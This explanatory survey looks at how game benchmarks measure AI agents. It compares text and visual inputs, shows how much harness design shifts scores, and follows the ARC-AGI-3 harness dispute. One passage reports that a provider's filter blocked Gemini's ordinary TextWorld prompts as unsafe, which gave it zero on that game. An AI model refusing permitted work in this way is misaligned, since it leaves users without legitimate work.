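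Berseth compared language models with programs that learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. Each of the 148 programs started with no knowledge and trained for two million steps on one task at one difficulty. Berseth tested the language model GPT-5 mini without practice. He tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, both as released and after training on 250,000 example moves from the reinforcement learning programs.

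| Agent | Navigation | Planning | Reasoning | Memory | Generalisation | Multi-agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, as released | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

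GPT-5 mini and the reinforcement-learning programs have almost the same overall score, but GPT-5 mini is much better at generalisation and the programs are much better in the multi-agent tasks. General strength can't explain that difference, which suggests that the tasks require different abilities. Correlations between task scores are weaker evidence of this when the models compared differ mostly in overall quality.

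The task groups may not measure the abilities they are named for. The language models were given only the current state of the grid, with no record of earlier steps, yet GPT-5 mini scored 0.35 on memory, its third-best result. It must have earned those points without recalling earlier steps. In one of the four memory tasks, the agent must ignore tempting traps on the way to a distant goal, which seems more like a test of planning.

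Scores also vary widely within a group. On the hard version of an energy-management planning task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 76% of the time and GPT-5 mini 12%. On another that involved combining tools, both succeeded at least 96% of the time. The overall score gives each group equal weight, so one generalisation task counts as much as three planning tasks. Berseth calls the groups diagnostic and says they are not a "validated cognitive taxonomy".

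The low reasoning scores also need careful interpretation. Three language models failed every attempt at five of the hard reasoning tasks, and the paper presents this as a basic limit of prompting. But these were the cheaper models from their families, with replies capped at 100 tokens and no history. A current leading model with more tokens for reasoning might do much better.

### What games leave out

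None of Orak's seven abilities covers working out what someone wants. A game usually states its goal as a rule or a number. In AutoGym's supplier task, the agent had to work out what the manager meant by "hitting the mark". A game could include a vague request, but its built-in score wouldn't show whether the agent had understood the request.

Games also rarely require knowledge of professional conventions, such as which accounting figure to report or how a software project organises its code. They rarely test whether an agent knows when to decline a task, as OSWorld and τ-bench do; in Tetris, for example, a player who declines to move loses.

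Domain benchmarks cover these abilities unevenly. SWE-bench accepts any code that passes the tests, even if a maintainer would find it unreadable. Fixes that make scoring fairer also tend to make the tasks less vague. When XLANG Lab clarified an instruction in OSWorld, or reviewers dropped a poorly described bug from SWE-bench, scores became more accurate, but agents had less to interpret.

Some games involve skills from ordinary work. In Orak's version of Minecraft, the agent acts by writing JavaScript. In Her Story, it searches a database of police interviews using keywords it chooses. But the Minecraft score depends only on whether the agent has obtained an item, and the Her Story score depends on how many clips the agent watched to finish the game. Neither game requires the agent to write code that someone else could maintain or a report that a colleague could use.

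### What domain benchmarks leave out

Domain benchmarks mostly use software covered in models' training data, such as Python libraries, online shops and spreadsheets. They seldom require an agent to discover how an unfamiliar system behaves. Some games do require this, including the wordless puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and the Agentick task in which the agent must infer hidden rules.

Baba Is You shows how specific such a test can be. Its rules are words on the board, and the player changes them by pushing the words. Breaking up "Wall Is Stop", for example, lets the player walk through walls. Orak gives partial credit for steps like this, but an agent must also build a winning rule to score more than 20%. On the first stage, GPT-5 and the human novices scored 100% every time, while six of the eight open models scored 20%.

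Many games don't test whether an agent can discover how they work. If the prompt explains the rules of Tetris, or the model was trained on many guides to it, the agent has nothing to discover. It still has to cope with chance and, in games such as StarCraft II, with an opponent trying to beat it. Those demands are uncommon in domain benchmarks.

Berseth argues more broadly that the code and mathematics problems developers use for training tend to be short and predictable, with no hidden information and no other agents. That description fits a mathematics question but is less accurate for SWE-bench, which the paper includes in its list. An agent that has to open files to find a bug starts with most of the relevant information hidden, and its first fix may reveal a second problem. Agentick also has gaps, including continual learning and long tasks with tools in messy settings.

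A domain benchmark could give an agent an invented office program with no manual to test how well it learns unknown rules. Someone would have to build the program first, and avoiding that kind of work is one reason to use ready-made games.

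## What do text-only and visually simple games fail to measure?

Many of the agents described so far played from text and never saw the screen. In Agentick, GPT-5 mini read a grid of characters. In Orak's text version of Street Fighter III, the harness gave the model its opponent's distance as "close" or "far". Software had already turned the game's state into text, so the scores can't show whether the model could have read it from the screen. Luo and colleagues warn that an agent given the game's state in words has more support than one that works a keyboard and mouse, and that a fair comparison has to track whether the model or the software does the perceiving.

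### Four ways to show an agent a game

- **Games made of text.** In TextWorld, the player explores a house by typing commands such as "cook potato with oven". The game has no pictures, so a text-only test leaves nothing out.
- **Grid games written as characters.** A Sokoban board becomes a few lines of symbols, one for each cell. This removes the artwork but keeps the layout.
- **Graphical games converted to text.** A program reads the game's state and describes it. In Orak's Super Mario, the model gets the positions and sizes of obstacles and enemies as numbers. *lmgame-Bench* has an optional part that does a similar job. Someone has to decide what the description includes.
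- **Games played from the screen alone.** The model gets pictures and has to find the obstacles and enemies itself.

Berseth shows one Agentick position in several formats, which makes it easy to see what each one reveals. The agent is in a building with three rooms. It needs the gold key to open the gold door, then the red key to open the red door, and the goal is behind that. Here are the five rows of the character grid that matter:

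```
#  Kg .  #  .  .  .  #  .  .  #
#  ^  .  #  .  .  .  #  .  .  #
#  .  .  Dg .  .  .  #  .  .  #
#  .  .  #  .  Kr .  #  .  .  #
#  .  .  #  .  .  .  Dr .  G  #
```

The arrow is the agent, `#` is a wall, `K` a key, `D` a door and `G` the goal. The letters `g` and `r` stand for gold and red.

The prose version puts the gold door "to your right (3 steps)". The distance is correct, but an agent that takes three steps to the right will hit a wall on the second. It has to go right, down and right again. The prose leaves out the walls between the rooms and the fact that the door is one row lower.

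| Format | What it gives away | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | the colour and distance of every object, even behind closed doors | inner walls, and how far up or down each object is |
| List of coordinates | the exact position of every object | inner walls |
| Character grid | every wall, object and empty cell | nothing about the layout, though vertical neighbours are a whole line apart in the text |
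| Picture | the layout as a player sees it | exact positions, and any cell that a nearer object covers |

The list of coordinates is close to what a converted graphical game provides. With the list, the model doesn't have to find the objects itself, but an agent that relies on it will still walk into walls.

Berseth tested four small Qwen models (0.8 to 4 billion parameters) with the grid and with the prose, and they consistently did better with the grid. The best model scored 0.228 with the grid and 0.181 with the prose on Agentick's 0-to-1 scale. Berseth suggests that a compact grid suits spatial reasoning better than a wordy description, but the prose also left out the walls, which could explain the difference. An evaluator would have to add the walls to the prose and rerun the test to separate the two explanations.

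Agentick can also produce pictures, but Berseth hasn't yet tested any vision-language models on them. The reinforcement-learning programs learned from pictures that the software had shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. This may have made a gold key hard to tell from a red one, so the format may also explain some of their failures.

### Adding pictures to text

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) made an early comparison of models playing with and without pictures, using six games that range from simple grid tasks to NetHack. In the language-only version, the model reads descriptions such as "a wall 5 steps ahead". In the other version, it gets the same text plus a picture of the current state, so a model that can use pictures should do at least as well as it does with text alone.

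| Model | Average progress, text only | Average progress, text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6% | 14.9% |

Four of the seven models did worse with pictures. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the added images confused GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. They think Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled the images better partly because Anthropic had trained it to use computers, which requires acting on what a screen shows.

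The two columns may not be fully comparable, since TextWorld has no visual version and the averages with pictures probably cover five games instead of six. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on TextWorld because Google's software rejected the prompts as unsafe. Without that game, its text-only average would be 25.2%, and almost all of its apparent gain would disappear. Leaving out TextWorld is less likely to explain GPT-4o's fall, because GPT-4o would need to have scored about 81% on that game.

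These are 2024 models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would play. The comparison also has no picture-only version, so it doesn't measure how well the models would have played without the text.

### Text, pictures or both in Orak

Park and colleagues filled that gap for five of Orak's games, using models from 2024 and 2025. They chose games in which the text contains only what a player could read from the screen, so the test is fairer than one in which the text gives information the picture doesn't show. Each cell in the table gives the score with text, with a picture and with both.

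| Game | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stardew Valley | 81.4 / 0.0 / 41.9 | 59.2 / 7.6 / 60.0 | 53.6 / 0.0 / 49.8 |
| Baba Is You | 20.0 / 6.7 / 20.0 | 73.3 / 20.0 / 86.7 | 46.7 / 20.0 / 20.0 |
| Street Fighter III | 29.7 / 23.7 / 24.3 | 13.3 / 16.7 / 20.0 | 16.7 / 23.3 / 33.3 |
| 2048 | 5.6 / 1.8 / 5.4 | 5.1 / 5.5 / 3.1 | 5.3 / 8.4 / 6.7 |

In Stardew Valley, the picture alone was nearly useless. GPT-4o earned more from its crops than the other two models when given text, but nothing when given only the picture. When it was given both, its score was almost half what it had been with text alone, even though it still had all the useful text, so the picture seems to have misled or distracted it. In Super Mario, the fifth game, all three models also did worse with a picture than with text.

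Gemini and Claude showed the opposite pattern in Street Fighter III. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but Claude's score doubled when it had both formats. Park and colleagues point out that the details of a fight are hard to put into words. A description that gives the distance between two fighters as one of three phrases leaves out much of what a player uses to time a kick.

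In six other games, the text gives more information than the screen. A StarCraft II agent, for example, is told what its buildings are producing and how far its research has progressed, wherever the camera is pointing. Park and colleagues tested these games with text alone and with text and pictures together, but left out the picture-only version because it would have been unfair. The results were again mixed. Adding pictures lowered GPT-4o's score on Ace Attorney from 85.3 to 53.5 but raised Claude's score on Pokémon Red from 63.9 to 72.2.

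### Playing from the screen alone

VideoGameBench forbids most kinds of help. The harness may not read the game's memory, draw a grid over the picture or keep a map of where the agent has been. The model gets the raw frames, the controls and a short statement of the goal, and may keep its own notes. The 2025 models tested on it hardly got past the start of any game.

The poor scores alone don't show which ability was missing, since an agent in Doom II has to see, aim, remember and plan. Zhang and colleagues therefore built three practice games with almost no strategy, each with ten targets or levels and a limit of 250 actions. The player clicks on circles in one, drags a circle along an on-screen path in another, and moves a marker through a maze with the arrow keys in the last.

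| Model | Clicking | Dragging | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Claude could find a circle and click on it every time but could drag only one of ten along its path. The interface didn't cause this, since one of the researchers completed all three games through the same interface. A text interface with a command such as "move the circle to the end of the path" would have hidden this weakness.

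The full games show a similar gap between seeing something and acting on it. In The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening, the models noticed that the exit was at the bottom of the screen and kept pressing "down" regardless of where the character was standing. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead.

Newer models have done better on a three-dimensional game. *Mastering PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 114 tasks in Pokémon Legends: Z-A, which is set in a city. The tasks involve navigating, interacting with characters and locating targets. At each step the agent gets four pictures: the current and previous views ahead, and the views to the left and right. It can reply with up to three actions, such as "rotate right", and has at most 360 steps. A checker can detect whether the game has reached the target state, but the agent can't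 read that state.

| Model, without further help | Success rate | Movement steps that moved nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.5% | 31.2% |

The last column counts steps in which the agent tried to move but stayed where it was, such as when something blocked its way. PokeGym then introduces a system that adjusts an agent over ten rounds of attempts at the same task. The system can rewrite the agent's advice to itself, add shortcuts that combine several actions, and crop, brighten or sharpen the pictures. With all three, GPT-5.4 succeeded 60.2% of the time. Removing the picture changes lowered this to 39.8%, a larger drop than removing either of the other parts caused.

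Cropping and brightening can't add information to a picture, so the gain suggests that GPT-5.4 had been missing information that was already there. The 20 points aren't an exact measure of how much poor visual perception lowers GPT-5.4's score, because the system's parts evidently depend on one another. Removing each part in turn lowers the score by 20, 13 and 10 points, or 43 in total, while the whole system adds only 23 points to GPT-5.4's unaided score. PokeGym also has no text version, so we can't tell how GPT-5.4 would do if it didn't have to interpret images.

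### Why simple graphics don't make a game easy

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on 20 Atari games, including Breakout, Pac-Man and Freeway. These games are visually much plainer, with blocky shapes and few objects, and their rules fit in a paragraph.

Each run lasts 30 seconds of game time, with ten actions per second. The game pauses while the model chooses its next one to ten actions. The model receives the current frame, its last three turns and up to three earlier turns in which it scored or lost a life. The harness also sends a text message when the model scores or loses a life, so even here the model doesn't depend entirely on the screen.

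The tested models include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They generally beat random play but not programs trained on a single game, which ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where they were available. The paper gives no human scores, although the researchers played every game to check that a person could learn it quickly.

Fu and colleagues wrote 60 questions with fixed answers about frames from ten games to find out where the models go wrong. Some ask what is in a single frame, such as how many yellow fish are in the sea. Others show several frames and ask which way something is moving. The rest ask for the next move. In Fishing Derby, for example, the question names the fish and asks whether the line should go left or right to catch it.

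| Model and reasoning effort | Objects and positions | Motion | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes about still pictures but got almost a third of the motion questions wrong. Some of those questions offer only two answers, so guessing would get half of them right. In one Breakout game, it described a ball falling to the left as falling to the right and moved the paddle five steps to the right. A text version that listed the ball's speed and direction would have removed the hard part.

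More reasoning didn't help much. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did slightly worse overall on the questions at high effort than at low effort. A model that misjudges where the ball is going will move the paddle to the wrong place, however carefully it plans.

Speed also matters in a game that pauses while the model thinks, because the model has to predict what will happen during the actions it chooses. In the shooting game Assault, an enemy shot appears and hits the player within about 0.2 seconds. A model that commits to ten actions is choosing a full second of play in advance. On Breakout, Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.6 points when it could choose only one action at a time and 3.7 when it could choose up to ten. That was the only clear difference among eight such comparisons.

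Some errors came from confusing earlier frames with the current one. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as still on the right after it had passed to the left, which matched earlier frames in the same prompt. Fu and colleagues retested 28 cases in which models had made position errors. The models made a position error in 39% of the cases when given the full history and in 11% when given only the current frame. Text games can also require an agent to remember past states, but they usually state the current one plainly.

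A game with simple graphics can also require difficult planning. BALROG includes Sokoban-style puzzles, and the models it tested never solved one, even though they could read the board as characters.

### What the newest models can see

GPT-5.6-Sol, the most recent model in the table above, scored 93% on motion, well ahead of GPT-5.4's 74%. AtariBench used it as the judge rather than a player, and had it answer the questions to check its reliability. We therefore don't know whether its better visual perception would lead to higher scores in the games.

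GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, examined 300 turns by three of the older models and found a clear failure in 106. It attributed 41 to errors in judging motion or predicting a path, 27 to choosing or carrying out an action, 19 to position, 15 to failing to see or recognise something, and only one to misunderstanding the rules. The judge can make mistakes, but its counts and the questions both suggest that the models knew how to play but often didn't know what was happening.

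*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos from five kinds of agent work, including 200 about games and 200 about websites and apps. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on games, with 70%, while GPT-5.6-Sol scored 62.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.5%. The team discarded easy questions, so these scores don't measure how often the models misread an ordinary screen.

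Gupta and colleagues also analysed the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In games, 71% of the mistakes came from misreading the state of play rather than misapplying the rules. On websites and apps, 78% came from failing to locate the right part of the screen. These shares are uncertain because Gemini categorised the mistakes and people checked only a sample of 100.

### Do text-only scores overstate ability?

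Scores from text-only games are an unreliable guide to how well an agent can work from a screen. GPT-4o's text-only score of 81.4 on Stardew Valley would be a poor predictor for an agent that scores zero when it has to use visual input. Text-only tests also tend to leave out timing and physical control. A model that writes "move right" doesn't have to judge how long to hold a key, or keep a mouse button pressed while following a curve.

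How much text overstates a model's ability varies from game to game, so no fixed correction works for all of them. In Street Fighter III, text may even understate what Claude can do.

Supporters of text-only games can reply that mixing every ability into one score makes failures hard to explain. An agent that loses a strategy game played from screen images may have planned badly or misread a number, while a text version rules out misreading an image. In BALROG's NetHack, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked separately. This happened even when the game was in text, so misreading an image can't explain the failure.

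Text-only games are also cheaper to run, so evaluators can repeat a test often enough to tell skill from luck. Berseth spent about $180 on GPT-5 mini's 3,700 episodes, or roughly five cents each, although the model could write only short replies. In AtariBench, one request contains about 5,000 tokens, and a 30-second run needs at least 30 requests, for a total of about 150,000 tokens or more. Paglieri and colleagues limited models to one picture at a time to limit computation, and Zhang and colleagues could afford only one run of each model on each game in VideoGameBench.

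Many useful agents work through text. A coding agent reads files and error messages, and AutoGym's office agents call functions. Some of OSWorld's desktop tasks need only a terminal. For these agents, a text-only game leaves out little that their job requires, and a low score on an Atari game may reflect a weakness that would never affect their work.

The reply is weaker for agents that use websites or desktop programs. WebArena's numbered lists and OSWorld's accessibility tree both depend on software that exposes its contents in that form. An agent that gets only a screenshot has to find the button in the image. As with games, a score from the text version of a domain benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have used the screen.

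### Testing the same game in both formats

An evaluator can learn more by giving one model the same game positions as text and as pictures. If the model does well with text and badly with pictures, it can solve the problem but can't read it from the picture. If it does badly with both, better visual perception alone probably won't help. If it does better with pictures, the text probably omits information or presents it confusingly.

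*VisGym* (2026) has examples of all three. It presents a maze, a sliding-block puzzle, a picture to reassemble, and equations made of matchsticks, each as an image and as text characters. GPT-5 did much better with text on most of them, often with three to four times the success rate. Models with downloadable weights did badly in both formats. On the matchstick equations, every model did better with the image. The text version built large digits out of many small characters, and their uneven shapes and spacing made them hard to recognise.

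Had the researchers tested only the matchstick puzzle, they might have concluded that GPT-5 reasons badly in text, when the problem was the awkward way the digits were written. Comparing text and image versions of a game works only if both contain the same information in a readable form. Agentick's prose would not meet this condition because it leaves out the inner walls. Evaluators can check for such problems by having people play both versions. They can also ask the model to copy out the board from the picture before it plays, and compare the copy with the real board.

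Comparing text and picture versions of a game can't measure timing if the game pauses while the model thinks in both. Measuring timing requires running the same game with and without the pause. Zhang and colleagues did this for three of the games in VideoGameBench. The best overall score was 0.48% without the pause and 1.6% with it, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the first is an average over ten games and the second over three. On Kirby's Dream Land, the only one of the three in which any model scored, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same single checkpoint in both versions, while GPT-4o reached it only with the pause. When the researchers reviewed the runs by hand, they saw better play in the paused games, but most of the improvement came before the first checkpoint, where it earned no points.

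## How much of a game score belongs to the model, and how much to its harness?

A harness can pause a game for a model, describe the screen in words, keep a record of earlier moves or supply advice about past mistakes. Any of these can change the same model's score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of 55 games with one harness and 98.6% on the same games with another.

### Perception, memory and reasoning modules

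The harness in *lmgame-Bench* consists of modules that an evaluator can turn on or off.

- **Perception.** In Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush, software reads the board from the game's own data and gives the model a list of objects and positions, such as "Box at (2,3)". In Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 looks at the screen and describes it.
- **Memory.** One part stores recent states and actions. The other, called reflection, contains short lessons about moves that went wrong, which o3 writes.
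- **Reasoning.** This lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. It is closer to a setting of the model than to extra software.

o3 is also one of the 13 models in the comparison, and it scored highest in most of the games. When GPT-4o plays with the full harness, a stronger model is therefore coaching it, and some of GPT-4o's score belongs to o3.

The published scores cover ten models that accept images, each playing six games, for 60 model-game pairs. Models beat random play in 36 of those pairs (60%) without the harness and in 52 (86.7%) with it.

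Some of those 52 wins are tiny. In Tetris, Llama 4 Maverick scored 10.3 with the harness, while random play scored 10.2 and varied by about 1.8 from run to run. The improvement was statistically significant in five of the games but not in Super Mario Bros. In that game, o1 travelled 1,434 units without the harness and 855 with it, although it played just once each way.

### One module at a time in Sokoban and 2048

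*lmgame-Bench* also tested six models on two games with each module separately. The table gives averages over three runs. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) placed no boxes in Sokoban under any condition, so the table leaves them out for that game.

| Game and model | Neither | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
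| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| 2048, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| 2048, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

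In Sokoban, nearly all the gain from the harness came from giving models the board as text. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro could already plan several pushes ahead but had trouble reading the board from a picture. The text didn't help the three weakest models, which presumably couldn't plan the pushes either.

Memory helped more than perception in the game 2048, raising the six models' average score from 84 to 108, while perception raised it to 94. Most of the gain from memory came from the three weakest models, which rose from far below the random-play average of 100.4 to about that level.

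*lmgame-Bench* concludes that the two modules together make the differences between models clearer. This was true in Sokoban, where the gap between the best and worst of the six models grew from 1.3 boxes to 5.3. But in 2048 the gap shrank from 76 points to 15, because the harness helped the weak models a lot and the strong ones hardly at all.

The modules' effects also aren't additive. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Sokoban, the memory module alone added 0.3 boxes and the perception module alone added 0.7, but the two together added 2.3. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding memory to perception seems to have lowered the score, though three runs are too few to be sure. Such a score can't be split into a model's share and a harness's share, because each module's effect depends on the model and on the other module.

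More memory can also raise costs without clearly improving scores. *GameWorld* varied how many earlier turns the harness showed to Qwen3-VL-235B, from none to two. Progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% for the agent that chose named actions and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% for the one that used a mouse and keyboard. The rise is about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. The fall may be real, since a model can learn little about what it was trying to do from a list of old clicks and coordinates. The amount of text and images per step more than doubled for both agents.

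### Why evaluators pause the game

If a game keeps running while a model responds, a slow model faces a harder task than a fast one, because its character may fall off a platform before it answers. *GameWorld* pauses the game while the model responds so that scores reflect the agent's decisions and not its speed.

A variant called GameWorld-RT, for "real time", leaves the game running. The team tried it with two Qwen models.

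| Agent | Seconds per step, unpaused | Progress, unpaused | Progress, paused (average of ten runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, mouse and keyboard | 6.2 | 33.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, mouse and keyboard | 2.4 | 33.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, named actions | 6.4 | 34.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, named actions | 3.4 | 32.9% | 30.7% |

Surprisingly, all four agents made more progress without the pause. *GameWorld* warns against comparing the two columns, because each agent still gets 100 actions but the game now also runs while it thinks. An action usually lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so 100 actions take 20 to 50 seconds of play in the paused version. Without the pause, at 6.2 seconds per step, they take more than ten minutes. This gives an agent far longer to pick up points, even if it stands still for much of that time.

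The same rule gives slow models more playing time than fast ones. In the mouse-and-keyboard version, the larger Qwen model got about two and a half times as much time as the smaller one, which may have hidden some of the harm from its slow replies. An evaluator who wants to measure how much slowness hurts performance would do better to give every agent the same number of minutes.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

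Turn-based games avoid the problem of speed. The most closely watched dispute about harnesses concerns a set of these games called ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the foundation to run prizes for progress on AI reasoning, and it set up its own studio to make the games.

At each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, select a cell or undo its last move. The prompt tells it that it's playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, explains that the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as door keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs to know only basic things, for example that objects persist, can block one another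 and may fall.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. An agent that presses keys at random should solve a later level less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person finishes all of them.

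### Scoring by the number of actions

The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses someone near the middle as the baseline. An agent that completes the level then scores

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

and an agent that doesn't complete it scores 0. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, and the game's score is the weighted average. Caps limit the extra credit for beating the human baseline.

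Here is an invented example, in which an agent gets through four levels and fails the fifth.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 160 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.28 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores about 22%. It completed four of five levels, but inefficiently, and squaring the ratio reduces the score sharply for extra actions. An agent that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would score 25%.

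People also find this measure demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%. A score of 50% therefore represents roughly average human performance, not half of it.

*ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent may reason for as long as it likes, or use tools to try out a plan, before it acts. The benchmark treats few actions as a sign of intelligence because an agent that understands a game doesn't need to try everything. That is a fair argument against brute force, but the action count doesn't measure how much computation went into each move. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), a paper on how to measure reasoning, also cautions that acting as efficiently as a person isn't the definition of good reasoning, and doesn't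 show that the agent understood the game in the same way.

### Three sets of games

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | shows people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | the foundation's own tests of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | the prize competition |

Scores from different sets of games aren't comparable. The public games are deliberately easier, and the private ones use rules that are mostly absent from the public ones. Anyone can also prepare for the public games. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying people's moves. The foundation never puts public scores on its official leaderboard.

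Most outside researchers can use only the public set. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that works out a game's rules by writing programs, reports results on the 25 public games because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use.

### The case against special harnesses

At release, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation tested models with a plain prompt, no tools and no help designed for the games, which it described as using no harness. It compared this to a person walking into a test centre for the first time.

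*ARC-AGI-3* supports that choice with an experiment. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The paper concludes that a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, and that a score achieved with one partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

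The first result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid moves, since it got a nearly perfect score through the same interface. Something else had been limiting its score, at least in that game.

### July 2026: what the model was allowed to remember

The foundation at first attributed the low scores to the models. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, it studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring reasoning errors that explained why both scored below 1%.

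OpenAI examined runs by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which played similarly poorly, and traced much of the confusion to two features of the foundation's harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Second, once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

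A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the 175,000-character limit holds about 42 grids. An agent would start to lose its first observations after about 40 actions, while some single levels take people about 50.

OpenAI first kept the model's reasoning, then replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's record when it gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so we don't know which mattered more.

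This makes the earlier diagnosis of reasoning errors look doubtful, or at least incomplete. A model that keeps losing track of its earlier reasoning can make the same mistakes as a model that reasons badly. You can tell the two apart by changing the harness, but not by watching replays.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's new score of 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's figure is for the public games and the Opus figure is for the semi-private ones. With the foundation's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If that ratio held under the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, which is below Opus 5. I would treat that estimate as a rough guide, since nobody has shown that the ratio holds.

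Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings acceptable if every customer can use them and they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He thought it could be unfair if companies used different settings, but was content as long as they report the settings and the cost.

### September 2026: one model, two harnesses

The foundation then began publishing two kinds of score, one from its standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter uses the model company's own system for preserving reasoning between turns and compacting long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores on the semi-private games, at several levels of reasoning effort.

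| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
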